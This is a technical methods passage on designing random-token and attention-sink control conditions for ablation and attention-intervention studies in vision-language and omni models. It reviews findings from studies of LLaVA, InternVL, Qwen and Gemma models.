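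Results are hard to interpret when a control changes both position and content. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) inserted commas at clause boundaries to see whether text models would predict later words better. Their control inserted the same number of random content words at random positions. They acknowledge that a difference between the two conditions could come from the comma or from the boundary. They partly separated these explanations by also inserting commas at fixed intervals. Inserting content words at clause boundaries would have completed the comparison.

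### Which tokens may enter the control

Multimodal studies mostly use random positions as controls, and the first decision is which pool of tokens to draw from. The pool should contain only tokens of the target's modality. If the targets are visual tokens and the pool also includes the question, some draws will delete words needed to understand what is being asked. The model will then fail regardless of the image, making the control look too damaging.

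The researcher should also intervene on the control at the same layers as the target. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested the effect of matching layers on attention heads in GPT-2 small. Of the five heads that mattered most for a copying task, four were in the first two layers. Removing these five one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn from anywhere in the model and 0.051 for heads drawn from the same layers as the five. Matching layers therefore nearly doubled the baseline, though it did not overturn the conclusion that the five heads matter for the task.

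Tokens that could never have held the information don't belong in the pool either. In the workshop example, these are the visual tokens of the first two-second chunk, which precede all the sound and make up a fifth of the visual tokens in a ten-second clip. If the pool includes them, an average of a fifth of each control set has no effect, and the contrast is too large.

Padding has the same effect. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, ran LLaVA-1.5 on photographs with borders added to make them square. When a 640 by 480 pixel photograph is padded this way, a quarter of the visual tokens cover the border, so a control drawn from the whole grid takes about a quarter of its tokens from the border.

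Whether to exclude the target tokens depends on the comparison. Drawing from the whole pool compares the target with a typical set of its size, and drawing from the rest compares it with everything else. The choice hardly matters for small targets. Suppose the target has n tokens, the pool has N including the target, and the effects of single tokens simply add up. The expected contrast without exclusion is then

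contrast = (1 − n/N) × contrast with exclusion

If the control tokens are drawn from a pool of 600 that includes 30 target tokens, the loss is 5%. With 300 target tokens the loss is 50%, because half of the average control set consists of target tokens. Excluding the target is therefore the better default for locating information. Huang did this for the layer-matched control and also drew each layer's replacement heads without repetition.

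Researchers face a similar decision about attention sinks, because some random draws will include one. If sinks have large effects, the control's average will represent neither the draws with sinks nor those without. Dangal and Shakya found an extreme case when measuring how attention falls with distance in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Attention was 87% lower at a distance of 95 tokens than at 5. At 100, where a sampled position landed on the first token of the text, it was almost four times as high as at 5. They dropped that distance from the analysis. In a tracing study with a separate attention-sink control, the researcher can leave sinks out of the random pool. If the target itself contains sinks, each random set should contain the same number.

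### Matching count, position and shape

The control should have as many tokens as the target in each example, not just on average. Objects vary in size, so a target that averages 33 tokens may cover 10 in one picture and 56 in another. A fixed control of 33 tokens is too large for the first picture and too small for the second. These errors don't cancel, because damage does not grow evenly with the number of tokens. In one experiment on LLaVA 1.5, increasing the number of ablated tokens from the five most important visual tokens to the top ten added 18 points of damage, but increasing it from 100 to 250 added none.

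A model may also receive the same picture more than once. InternVL-3.5, the second model family that Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested, takes in a small version of the whole image (the global view) and several enlarged tiles (the local view). Replacing an object's tokens in the global view lowered the model's success at locating the object by 36.4 points, while replacing them in the tiles lowered it by 9.7. A control with the right total number of tokens but too many from the tiles would therefore understate the effect of replacing random tokens. The number of tokens has to match within each view, and within each frame of a video.

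A visual token's position can matter regardless of what the token shows. Basu and colleagues found that the words of the question drew mainly on the last 36 or so visual tokens in LLaVA. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained classifiers to read a token's place in the grid from its vector. Where the visual tokens enter the language model, the classifiers could still identify only the four corners well. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that the model uses these corners to locate the end of each row. A uniform draw will sometimes include a corner, which objects in photographs seldom cover, and may then disrupt the model's representation of layout without removing information about an object. To prevent this, the researcher can draw each control token from the same band of rows as its target token, or from the same distance to the centre.

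Most studies do not match the shape of the random token set to that of the tokens being tested. Tokens that cover an object or a sound usually lie side by side, while random tokens are scattered. In Qwen2.5-Omni, 25 adjacent audio tokens cover a full second of sound. Removing 25 tokens scattered over a ten-second clip takes out about a tenth of every sound and leaves each one recognizable.

To build a control of the same shape, the researcher records the target as a pattern of rows and columns, slides it elsewhere in the grid, and rejects any placement that leaves the grid or overlaps the target. A block of 6 by 5 tokens has 380 placements in LLaVA's 24 by 24 grid, and at most 99 of them overlap the target, which leaves at least 281 possible controls. These provide much less independent evidence than 281 separate draws because they overlap one another heavily. At most 15 can fit in the grid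 without overlapping the target or each other. For audio, the pattern is a stretch of time. For video, the researcher should include the object's outline in every frame and shift all the outlines together, because a block that covers only one frame leaves the object intact in the others.

Very large targets leave no room for a shifted copy. The researcher can cut the target into smaller blocks and test each against blocks elsewhere, or restrict the analysis to examples where a copy fits and report how many examples were excluded.

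### Repeating the draw and keeping it

One random set can be unrepresentative, which matters more when all examples share it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a study of attention heads, used one random set of heads for all examples, originally drawn with a single random seed. Tests with eight more seeds showed that the original control result was typical for the language model OLMo 1B, with a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points between seeds. In Pythia 1B, differences between seeds dominated the result. The study recommends at least five seeds when the control's effect is large or has an unexpected sign.

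With tokens, the researcher normally draws a new set for each picture, so one pass through a thousand pictures already contains a thousand draws. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used three seeds on 2,248 labelled objects. For the smaller LLaVA model, the averages differed between seeds by a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.65 points. Stable averages of this kind don't show that single draws are harmless. A handful of them may hit something important, which a researcher will notice only by looking at results picture by picture. (A significance test has its own requirements for the number of draws.)

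Huang's 1,000 control sets needed no extra runs of the model because they reused the effects of the 144 heads, measured one at a time. For tokens, each control set needs its own run, because the sum of single-token effects can be misleading. If neighbouring tokens hold copies of the same information, removing any one of them has little effect, so the sum would badly underestimate the large effect of removing them all.

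The researcher should save the positions drawn for each example and reuse them for every model, layer and intervention strength that shares the same token grid. Otherwise a difference between layer 10 and layer 20 may come from different draws. Saved positions also let others check how many target or sink tokens each set contained. At a minimum, the researcher should record the seeds. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) lists them in an appendix table, including seeds 2026 to 2045 for a control of 20 random directions and 4096 to 4155 for another of 60. Dangal and Shakya show why such records help. In one of their experiments, repeat runs with the same settings gave average effects that differed by a factor of up to two, depending on the sample.

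### Objects, gradients and random tokens in LLaVA

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known use of a random-token control in a vision-language model. It tests whether LLaVA 1.5 keeps information about an object in the visual tokens that cover it or in a few tokens that summarize the whole picture.

The photographs came from COCO, a large collection of images with outlined and labelled objects. The researchers kept simple scenes with fewer than four labelled objects, where the target object was small (1,000 to 2,000 square pixels) and the only one of its kind. They then covered the object with noise and kept the picture only if the model recognized the object before but not afterwards, which left 4,318 images.

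In the ablation, Neo and colleagues replaced chosen visual tokens with the average visual token from 50,000 other images before the tokens entered the language model. Using the average keeps the vectors at a length typical of the model's inputs. They then asked the model to describe the image, asked whether the object was present, and, for 100 hand-picked images, asked a short question such as "What is on the bed?" They measured the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

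They compared five kinds of token set.

- Object tokens cover the object.
- Object tokens with a buffer also include one or two rings of neighbours.
- Register tokens have vectors more than two standard deviations longer than average. Earlier work suggested that such tokens store features of the whole image.
- Random tokens come from anywhere in the picture, in fixed numbers from 5 to 250.
- High-gradient tokens are those that a method called integrated gradients ranks as most important for the answer "Yes" when the question is whether the object is present. The method moves the input in small steps (50 here) from a neutral baseline to its real value and adds up how strongly each token pushes the answer along the way.

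For LLaVA 1.5, these were the percentages of correct answers lost:

| Tokens replaced | Number (average) | Description | Yes or no | Short question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and one ring | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Object and two rings | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| Register | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| High-gradient | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
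| Random | 250 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

In the descriptions, intervening on the object's tokens and one ring of neighbouring tokens has an effect 69 points larger than intervening on 40 random tokens, and 23 points larger than intervening on 40 high-gradient tokens. Both controls contain slightly more tokens than the target, which if anything favours the controls. Neo and colleagues conclude that the model stores information about an object in the tokens that cover it and those nearby.

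The percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no questions seem to come from about 40 images, far fewer than 4,318. They are all multiples of 1/39, or of 1/41 in the random rows (71.79% is 28/39 and 2.44% is 1/41), so the 2.4% for random tokens would be a single image. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, gives firmer support because its yes-or-no percentages fit a sample of 488 images. Its losses on those questions were 86.5% for the object with one ring, 26.6% for 40 high-gradient tokens and zero for 40 random ones.

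### Why random tokens are easy to beat

Removing 40 of LLaVA's 576 tokens at random (7%) removes, on average, 0.9 of the 12.6 tokens that cover an object. Removing 250 still leaves about seven. The random-token control therefore tests a model while every object is still largely visible, and few models would fail under that condition.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested much heavier random deletion on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. They randomly deleted 75% of the visual tokens, and the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen3 model fell by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of their visual tokens deleted than with all of them present. It is therefore a very easy test to check whether deleting a target set does more harm than deleting an equal number of scattered tokens.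 A positive result shows that the rest of the picture can't fully replace the target set, which is true of almost any complete object.

The gradient ranking is a stronger control because it is designed to find tokens that affect the answer, wherever they are. If ablating the object's tokens does more harm than ablating the top-ranked ones, the hypothesis predicts important tokens better than a general-purpose method. A tie would not count against the hypothesis, because the ranking may have selected the object's own tokens, which Neo and colleagues did not exclude from this control. A study that uses a gradient control should report how much the two sets overlap and add a version that ranks only tokens outside the object. If ablating the object's tokens also does more harm than ablating the top-ranked tokens in that version, the ranking found no equally large set elsewhere that matters as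 much.

The fairest test of Neo and colleagues' claim would be to remove a block of tokens of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image and measure how often the model fails to mention the object. If the object disappeared from 5% of descriptions, the case for local storage would be much stronger than a control using scattered tokens can make it. If it disappeared from 40%, a good part of the 71.8% would come from removing any solid region of that size. The second outcome seems unlikely, given how well these models work with missing tokens, but no scattered control can rule it out.

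A related experiment in the same study comes closer to this. On the short questions, the researchers stopped the last token, where the answer forms, from attending to the object's tokens and one ring of neighbours at all layers. Performance fell to 67% of normal. When they blocked all the other visual tokens instead, it fell only to 82%. This control blocked many times more tokens and left no other object visible to the last token, yet it did less harm. They also blocked the bottom row of visual tokens from attending to the rest of the picture, which changed nothing. This is evidence against the suggestion by Basu and colleagues that the last visual tokens summarize the image, at least for naming objects.

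### What the filter and the register arm can show

Neo and colleagues kept only pictures in which hiding the object made the model fail. This filter affects how far the result generalizes, and it built in some of the object's advantage over random tokens. The ablation still tests whether information about the object stayed in the object's own tokens. The filter hid the object before the vision encoder processed the picture, but the ablation removed tokens afterwards, when the encoder could already have spread that information across the grid. The results suggest that it spread a little way, because also ablating one ring of neighbours raised the loss from 33.3% to 71.8%.

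Without such a filter, removing the object often changes little. Lan and colleagues blacked out exactly the object's pixels in POPE pictures that contained it, and LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" 87% of the time, down from 97%. Blacking out the whole rectangle around the object lowered this to 71%. They take the difference as a sign that the surroundings support the answer. But the rectangle also hides more of the picture, and they did not hide an equal extra area elsewhere, so the further drop may partly reflect how much was hidden. The same uncertainty applies to Neo and colleagues' rings of neighbours. In both cases, testing a shifted block of the same shape would help to separate the effect of location from the effect of size.

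The register arm has a different problem. It replaced an average of 3.1 tokens, against 33.4 for the object with one ring, so the 5.1% and 71.8% of descriptions lost are not comparable. The register effect does not look weak against sets of similar size, since replacing five random tokens eliminated 0% of descriptions and replacing five high-gradient tokens eliminated 2.6%. With about 40 images, though, these differences amount to one or two pictures. Register tokens also have unusually long vectors, so replacing them with the average token changes them more than it changes other tokens. For these reasons, the arm can't support a ranking of register tokens against object tokens. It supports the narrower claim that the model doesn't need register tokens to describe objects, because it still described nearly every object after all the tokens that met the definition were replaced.

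Schaumlöffel and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. In LLaVA-7B, register tokens made up about 1% of the visual tokens. Replacing them changed the model's success at locating objects from 35.3% to 35.1%, and a random 1% left it at 35.5%. Shrinking the object's outline by two tokens on every side also left about 1%, and replacing those gave 34.7%. At this size, then, even tokens from the middle of the object have almost no effect. (Small objects vanish completely when the outline shrinks that far, which pulls the last figure toward no change.)

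### The same design on video

*CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) applied the design to video. It used four frames from each clip of household activities and kept about 641 examples that passed a similar filter. The largest object set, which, judging by its size, includes two rings of neighbours, averaged 573 tokens in a video-trained version of LLaVA-NeXT. Replacing this set with average tokens eliminated 92.6% of the correct answers to open questions, such as which object a person threw, while replacing 900 random tokens eliminated 10.7%.

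The control has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the target, so token count can't explain the gap. However, the control sizes are fixed at between 100 and 900 tokens, while the object's size varies from clip to clip. Scattering is also an even weaker test in video than in a photograph, because the object usually appears in several frames and each frame keeps most of its tokens.

In LLaVA-NeXT, the damage from replacing random tokens grew steadily, from 2.3% at 100 tokens to 10.7% at 900. In a second model from the same study, a version of LLaVA-OneVision trained only on images, it stayed between 14.6% and 15.3% over the same range, and replacing 13 register tokens also caused a 15.3% loss. A loss that doesn't depend on how many tokens the researcher replaces cannot measure the information in those tokens. Perhaps about 15% of the answers were so close to changing that any disturbance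 changed them, or perhaps the code for replacing tokens altered something else. Running the original vectors through the same code would distinguish these explanations. Either way, about 15 points of the 69.1% lost with the object's tokens are probably generic disruption, and the comparison with random tokens rightly removes them.

### Two localization studies from 2026

Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked models to name the objects in a picture and to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. For their filter, they removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background, which looks more natural than noise. In LLaVA-7B, replacing the object's tokens (8% of the total) cut localization from 35.3% to 5.9% and naming from 58.1% to 19.4%. Replacing a random 8% of tokens left localization at 35.1% and naming at 56.6%.

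They repeated the test on a second collection of photographs, Pascal VOC, with equal numbers of object, high-gradient and random tokens. These are the success rates for InternVL-3.5:

| Tokens replaced | Localization | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 97.1% |
| Object | 26.4% | 52.9% |
| High-gradient | 27.0% | 89.3% |
| Random | 83.8% | 97.3% |

The object's tokens appear decisive for localization when compared with random tokens, with a contrast of 57 points, but the contrast with high-gradient tokens is less than one point. For naming, the object's tokens beat both controls by wide margins. The near tie in localization may mean that the high-gradient tokens, chosen using gradients computed separately for each task, were the object's own tokens, or that other parts of the picture matter as much for drawing the box. Measuring the overlap between the object's tokens and the high-gradient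 tokens would settle the question.

They also tried a form of random content, shuffling the tokens within the object's outline so that each position received a vector from elsewhere in the same object. Naming barely changed in any model. Localization stayed at 35.3% in LLaVA-7B but fell from 72.6% to 37.7% in InternVL. They conclude that the arrangement of tokens inside an object is largely irrelevant to the bounding box, which fits the LLaVA result much better than the InternVL one.

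In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model has to locate two objects precisely in order to say how they are arranged. They used 614 photographs, each showing two objects in an arrangement such as one to the left of the other. Of the studies here, theirs matches token counts most closely. For every object mask, and for versions one token wider or narrower, they replaced an equal number of random tokens and averaged the results over three seeds.

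Having two objects also gives the design something close to a shape-matched control. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the first object's tokens cut success at locating it from 84.5% to 19.6%, while success with the second object hardly changed (86.6% to 86.3%). Replacing the second object's tokens left success at 84.3% for the first object and cut it to 25.6% for the second. Each object is a solid region with real content, and the two are roughly similar in size (4.2% and 6.5% of the tokens), so a general reaction to having a solid region replaced can't explain the pattern. A control that replaced scattered random tokens could not have ruled that out. Other researchers can use the same design wherever a scene has two labelled objects or two separate sounds.

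The random control matters more for their question about arrangement. Replacing the first object's tokens lowered accuracy on spatial relations from 96.1% to 94.8%, while replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it to 95.4%, a difference of 0.6 points, or about four photographs. When one ring of neighbouring tokens was also replaced, accuracy fell to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for random tokens, a difference of 4.8 points. Liu and colleagues infer that the model relies on the rough layout around an object more than on its exact outline. Replacing a solid block of tokens elsewhere would again be the better comparison, because the wider mask also makes a larger hole.

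Their results for LLaVA-7B can't help with that question because the intact model did no better than chance. It answered 24.8% of the four-option relation questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, and its accuracy stayed between 24.4% and 24.9% whichever tokens they replaced. Before running any control, the researcher should check that the intact model scores far enough above chance for an ablation to lower its accuracy.

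## Building an attention-sink control

Scattered random tokens receive little attention, so they make a poor comparison for a target that the model attends to heavily. An attention-sink control uses tokens that also receive heavy attention but, according to many researchers, contain little information about the input. If ablating the sinks does as much harm as ablating the target, heavy attention alone could explain the result. This control is harder to build than a random one, because most images have only a handful of sinks and different rules for finding them pick out different tokens. Removing a sink can also either have no effect or break the model.

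### Why sinks form

The softmax gives a token with attention score s_j the weight

w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k), summed over all available tokens k

Because these weights sum to one, an attention head must put its weight somewhere. Suppose a head responds to colour words and the input contains none. If the head spread its weight over all the tokens, it would add an average of irrelevant vectors to the hidden state. In trained models, most of the weight goes instead to a token with a very small value vector (the vector that attention multiplies by the token's weight before summing). Zhang and colleagues studied sinks in ten vision-language models and found that a visual sink's value vector was typically less than a tenth as long as the median image token's. A head that puts 95% of its weight on such a token and 5% on ordinary ones has an output at most about 15% as long as an ordinary value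 vector (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05).

The small output from sinks can still matter. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) split a head's output into the part from sinks and the part from all other tokens. Since most tokens attend strongly to the same sink, the sink part acts as a shared bias, adding roughly the same vector everywhere. The model may depend on this vector even if it contains no information about the input.

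All ten models had a text sink, usually the first token or another token near the start of the prompt. Visual sinks are image tokens that attract attention in the same way, and some models have almost none. Visual sinks took 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B, which uses the language model Qwen2.5, and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which uses Qwen3, although both models share a vision encoder. A researcher should check that a model has visual sinks before planning a control around them.

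### Four ways to find a sink

The most direct rule measures attention. Zhang and colleagues average the weight that image token j receives over all heads and all tokens of the question, which gives a_j, and divide it by the total for the image:

r_j = a_j / Σ a_k, summed over all image tokens k

If attention were spread evenly over n image tokens, each would receive a share of 1/n. A token j counts as a sink if its share r_j is at least 100 times that (n · r_j ≥ 100) and it lies outside the box around the object. Because the shares sum to one, at most n/100 tokens can meet this threshold. That allows up to 33 sinks in a Qwen3-VL image of about 3,300 tokens but only 5 among LLaVA-1.5's 576, so the same threshold is much stricter for a model with fewer image tokens.

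Without the box, this rule would also select tokens that receive attention because they show the requested object. If a dataset has no boxes, the researcher can change the question instead, and those tokens should then lose attention. Zhang and colleagues substituted a generic prompt and found that the old and new sets of sinks overlapped by 73% to 92% (tokens in both sets divided by tokens in either).

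Vector length is a second criterion and doesn't require an attention map. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, apply it inside the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most tokens there had a length below 60, while three to five per image exceeded 100, the threshold they chose. (Neo and colleagues' register tokens come from a relative version of this rule.)

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, look for extreme values, known as massive activations, in a few fixed dimensions of the hidden state. In LLaMA-2-7B, the language model underlying LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first token has such values in dimensions 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096. LLaVA's visual sinks have them in the same two dimensions. The score for a hidden state x with N dimensions is

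φ(x) = max over d in D of |x[d]| / √( (1/N) Σ x[i]² )

where D is the set of sink dimensions, which depends on the language model. A token is a sink if φ is at least 20. The ratio φ²/N is the share of the vector's squared length that comes from one dimension, so in LLaMA-2-7B the threshold requires a single number out of 4,096 to supply about 10% of it.

The last rule compares keys. An attention score is the product of a query, computed from the attending token, and a key, computed from the token that receives the attention. Tokens with similar keys therefore attract attention from the same queries. Zhang and colleagues measure how closely an image token's key k_j points in the direction of the text sink's key k_t:

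c_j = cos( k_j − k̄, k_t − k̄ )

Here k̄ is the mean key of the image tokens, and subtracting it removes what all image keys share. They average this centred cosine over the key heads and use 0.5 as the threshold.

### How well the rules work

Zhang and colleagues compared six detectors on V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large pictures. Seven of their ten models were sink-bearing, meaning that visual sinks held more than 15% of the attention within the image at the layer where the sinks were strongest. They used the attention rule to define the sinks, then tested how well each of the other features separated them from the remaining image tokens. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sink scores higher than a randomly chosen non-sink, so 50% is chance.

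| Feature | Mean AUC, seven models | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Long hidden state | 80.1% | 25.0% |
| Short value vector | 72.0% | 8.0% |
| Short key | 77.4% | 49.0% |
| Similar scores from all question tokens | 78.4% | 65.0% |
| Cosine with the text sink's key | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Centred cosine with the text sink's key | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Only the centred cosine reached 99% in every model with sinks. Hidden-state length worked in the models that use Qwen3 and in Pixtral-12B, but not reliably in Gemma-4. In the smallest Gemma-4, sinks tended to have shorter hidden states than other tokens. The comparison used total length, not Kang and colleagues' ratio, so it doesn't show how their rule would have performed.

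A high AUC doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked tokens are sinks. The smallest Gemma-4 has 2.6 sinks among about 1,080 image tokens, so if even 1% of the other tokens rank above the sinks, ten or eleven ordinary tokens come first. Zhang and colleagues also selected as many top-ranked tokens as each image had sinks. In Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral, 95% to 100% of these tokens were sinks, but in the three sizes of Gemma-4 the figures were 61%, 18% and 7%. A control chosen by key alignment in the smallest Gemma-4 would consist almost entirely of ordinary tokens. The researcher should therefore confirm that the selected tokens receive heavy attention.

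There is also evidence that key alignment causes the attention. In four models, Zhang and colleagues gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and those tokens then took 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. When they removed the sink direction from the real sinks' keys, the sinks' share fell to zero. (In Pixtral, whose image keys all point away from the text sink, they had to move the sinks' keys to the typical value for the image instead.)

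Yoo and colleagues found that Kang and colleagues' rule flagged 25% to 33% of all tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, including tokens that showed objects named in the question. With the threshold raised from 20 to 30, the rule still flagged 6% to 8% of tokens in the 7B version, but at most 0.13% in the 3B version. The sink dimensions have large values in nearly 90% of the 7B version's tokens, so a large value there doesn't distinguish a sink from other tokens.

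An older rule from text-only models selects a token if the absolute value of one of its activations is above 100 and also more than 1,000 times the layer's median absolute value. The rule typically finds one token per layer, near the start of the prompt, so it is a stable way to find the text sink but doesn't supply any visual tokens for a control.

Visual sinks appear around layer 2 in LLaVA-1.5-7B but only near the middle layers in the larger Qwen3-VL models. If a researcher detects sinks in layer 30 and intervenes in layer 5, the control may alter tokens that do not yet receive unusual attention. Researchers should detect sinks in the clean run, at the same layer as the intervention, and report how many they found there.

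### How blocking a sink changes the other weights

When a researcher blocks a set of tokens, the remaining weights grow to compensate. If the blocked tokens held a share a of the attention, each remaining weight becomes

w′_j = w_j / (1 − a)

The factor is 2.5 for a = 0.6 and 1.02 for a = 0.02, so two sets with the same number of tokens can disturb attention by very different amounts.

The share has to come from all the attention weights, including those on text. The visual sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B held 66% of the attention within the image, but most of the question's attention goes to the text sink. When Zhang and colleagues removed the visual sinks' attention by editing their keys, the text sink's average share in this model rose from 57% to 67%, a factor of about 1.18. If all the other weights grew by the same factor, the visual sinks had held about 15% of the total. In InternVL3.5-8B, the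 text sink's share rose from 44% to 65%, a factor of about 1.5.

An average over heads can hide much larger changes in individual heads. Suppose one head puts 90% of its attention on the blocked tokens and another puts 30%. The formula gives a factor of 2.5 for their mean of 60%, but the actual factors are 10 and 1.43. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split in every model with sinks, where the heads that attended most to sinks attended least to the object in question. Researchers should therefore calculate the factor for each head and report the spread.

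The attention freed from visual sinks mostly goes to text sinks. Because the remaining tokens' attention increases proportionally, the token that already had the most gains the most. With the figures above, about two thirds of the attention from Qwen3-VL-8B's visual sinks would go to the text sink. In the four models that have sinks and whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt, attention to the object in question stayed about the same. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, likewise found that after they deleted visual sinks from LLaVA-1.5-7B, text sinks in the system prompt took over the attention.

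Blocking a visual sink can therefore have little effect on the head's output even when a is large, because the weight moves from one small value vector to another. The factor 1/(1 − a) measures only how much the weights change. The effect on the output also depends on the blocked tokens' value vectors, so a target and a control with the same factor can disturb the model by different amounts.

### Too few sinks to match the target

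Under the strict attention rule, the seven sink-bearing models had between one and five visual sinks per image. Pixtral-12B had one, InternVL3.5-8B had 1.5 on average and Qwen3-VL-4B had 4.9. Increasing the number of image tokens from about 3,300 to 12,200 raised the count in Qwen3-VL-8B only from 3.9 to 6.1. There are therefore too few sinks to match the size of larger target sets. Neo and colleagues' sets of object tokens with one ring of neighbours averaged 33 tokens, and targets in video can run to hundreds.

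One remedy is to shrink the target to the number of sinks, for instance by keeping its four most attended tokens. This makes the comparison fair, but it tests a much narrower hypothesis and may produce no effect. In Schaumlöffel and colleagues' experiment, replacing about 1% of LLaVA's visual tokens had almost no effect, even when those tokens were in the middle of the object. If four target tokens and four sinks have the same effect, it could be because four tokens are too few to matter.

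Another option is to loosen the definition. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a centred cosine above 0.5 selects about seven tokens per image. Four are sinks under the strict rule. The other three receive 10 to 100 times the attention they would get if it were spread evenly, and their keys align just as closely with the text sink's, so including them is reasonable. But lowering the threshold to 0.4 selects 17 tokens, and lowering it to 0.3 selects 84, most of which are ordinary.

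Lowering the attention threshold to 10 times the even share would also put target tokens into the control, because tokens that show the object in question tend to receive 10 to 100 times the even share. In models with few or no real sinks, the strict threshold of 100 can do the same. For InternVL3-8B, 85% of the image tokens above that threshold lay inside the box around the object.

The third remedy is to match attention mass by choosing control tokens that together receive about as much attention as the target, regardless of how many tokens that takes. The control can then include ordinary tokens to match the count as well. In a hypothetical example, the last token gives 15% of its attention to a target of 30 tokens, and the image has four strict sinks that receive 7% each.

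| Blocked tokens | Count | Attention held | Factor on other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 30 | 15% | 1.18 |
| All four sinks | 4 | 28% | 1.39 |
| Random ordinary tokens | 30 | 1% | 1.01 |
| Two sinks | 2 | 14% | 1.16 |
| Two sinks and 28 ordinary tokens | 30 | 15% | 1.18 |

Only the mixed set in the last row matches the target in both respects. It should accompany the random control, because the difference between those two sets shows how much the sinks add. If the mixed set lowers the answer's probability by 0.08 and the random set lowers it by 0.07, the sinks add only 0.01, so heavy attention to them explains almost none of a target effect of 0.30.

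Of the three, matching attention mass seems the best default for large targets, although the argument for it is based on the arithmetic and not on an experiment. It can't match every head, since a target and a set of sinks rarely receive their attention from the same heads. If the image has too few sinks, the researcher may also have to use other heavily attended tokens, some of which may be relevant to the question. In the workshop clip, tokens that show a hand gripping the drill would make a strict control for the workbench, but they could hold the information the researcher is trying to locate.

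### Inert sinks

Kang and colleagues provide the clearest example of a sink control with almost no effect. At each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they blocked text tokens from attending to visual sinks. Performance on POPE hardly changed, but it dropped significantly when they masked the same number of random visual tokens.

The result for the sinks is easier to accept than the result for the random tokens. Kang and colleagues drew new random tokens at every layer, while the sinks stay much the same across layers, an inconsistency they acknowledge. With eight tokens drawn at each of 32 layers, the random draws would include about 36% of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens at least once. Even so, the drop with random tokens is hard to reconcile with Lan and colleagues' finding that the same model lost only about 3% on the same benchmark when they deleted 75% of its visual tokens.

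Zhang and colleagues explain why removing sinks can be harmless. They divided the length of the sinks' contribution to each head's output by the length of the whole output.

| Model | Sinks' share of attention within the image | Sinks' contribution relative to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 13% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 16% |
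| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 120% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 107% |

In the first four models, the sinks receive much of the attention paid to the image but contribute little. Their value vectors are short and point in nearly the same direction as the text sink's, so the text sink can replace their contribution. Removing attention to them changed accuracy by at most three points.

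Sinks like these make a control that is very easy to beat. Suppose ablating the workbench tokens lowers the probability of "drill" by 0.20 and ablating the sinks lowers it by 0.01. The contrast of 0.19 shows that heavy attention alone is not enough to produce the effect, but ablating almost any tokens with ordinary value vectors might also have had a larger effect than ablating the sinks. A random control that lowers the probability by 0.05 would be harder to beat. The study should report the contrast with each control and, if possible, the sinks' contribution to the output.

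Restoring a sink can also have little effect, because restoration changes the run only where the clean and corrupted states differ. For each image, Fan and colleagues took the sinks that arise in the vision encoder and averaged their vectors at the input to LLaVA's language model. Across 1,000 images, these averages had cosine similarities above 0.99. If a sink's state is nearly the same whatever the image shows, copying the clean state into the corrupted run changes almost nothing.

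### Sinks that the model depends on

The opposite failure occurs when a control includes a sink that the model can't work without. Yoo and colleagues showed this in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by setting the sink dimensions of selected tokens to zero and testing the model on AVHBench, an audio-visual hallucination benchmark.

| Tokens whose sink dimensions they disabled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.60% |
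| The text sink | 0% |
| One random token flagged by Kang and colleagues' rule | 69.87% |
| All tokens flagged by that rule, except the text sink | 71.06% |

Guessing on yes-or-no questions would give about 50% accuracy, so zero accuracy suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers. A control set that contained the text sink would do more harm than almost any target. The contrast would then be strongly negative, and a researcher might conclude that the target held no special information, even though the contrast was negative because the control had broken the model.

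The 71.06% result is weaker evidence than it seems that the model can do without the other flagged tokens. The intervention changed only the sink dimensions of each vector. The rule flags about a quarter of this model's tokens on AVHBench, so the flagged set also included many ordinary visual tokens. Disabling one flagged token lowered accuracy more than disabling all of them, so differences of about a point may be noise.

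How much a sink matters also depends on the intervention. In the same model, Yoo and colleagues set the largest dimension of the text sink's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink but left its hidden state alone. The model still worked, but its accuracy on two other benchmarks fell from 65.79% to 61.31% and from 54.14% to 48.62%.

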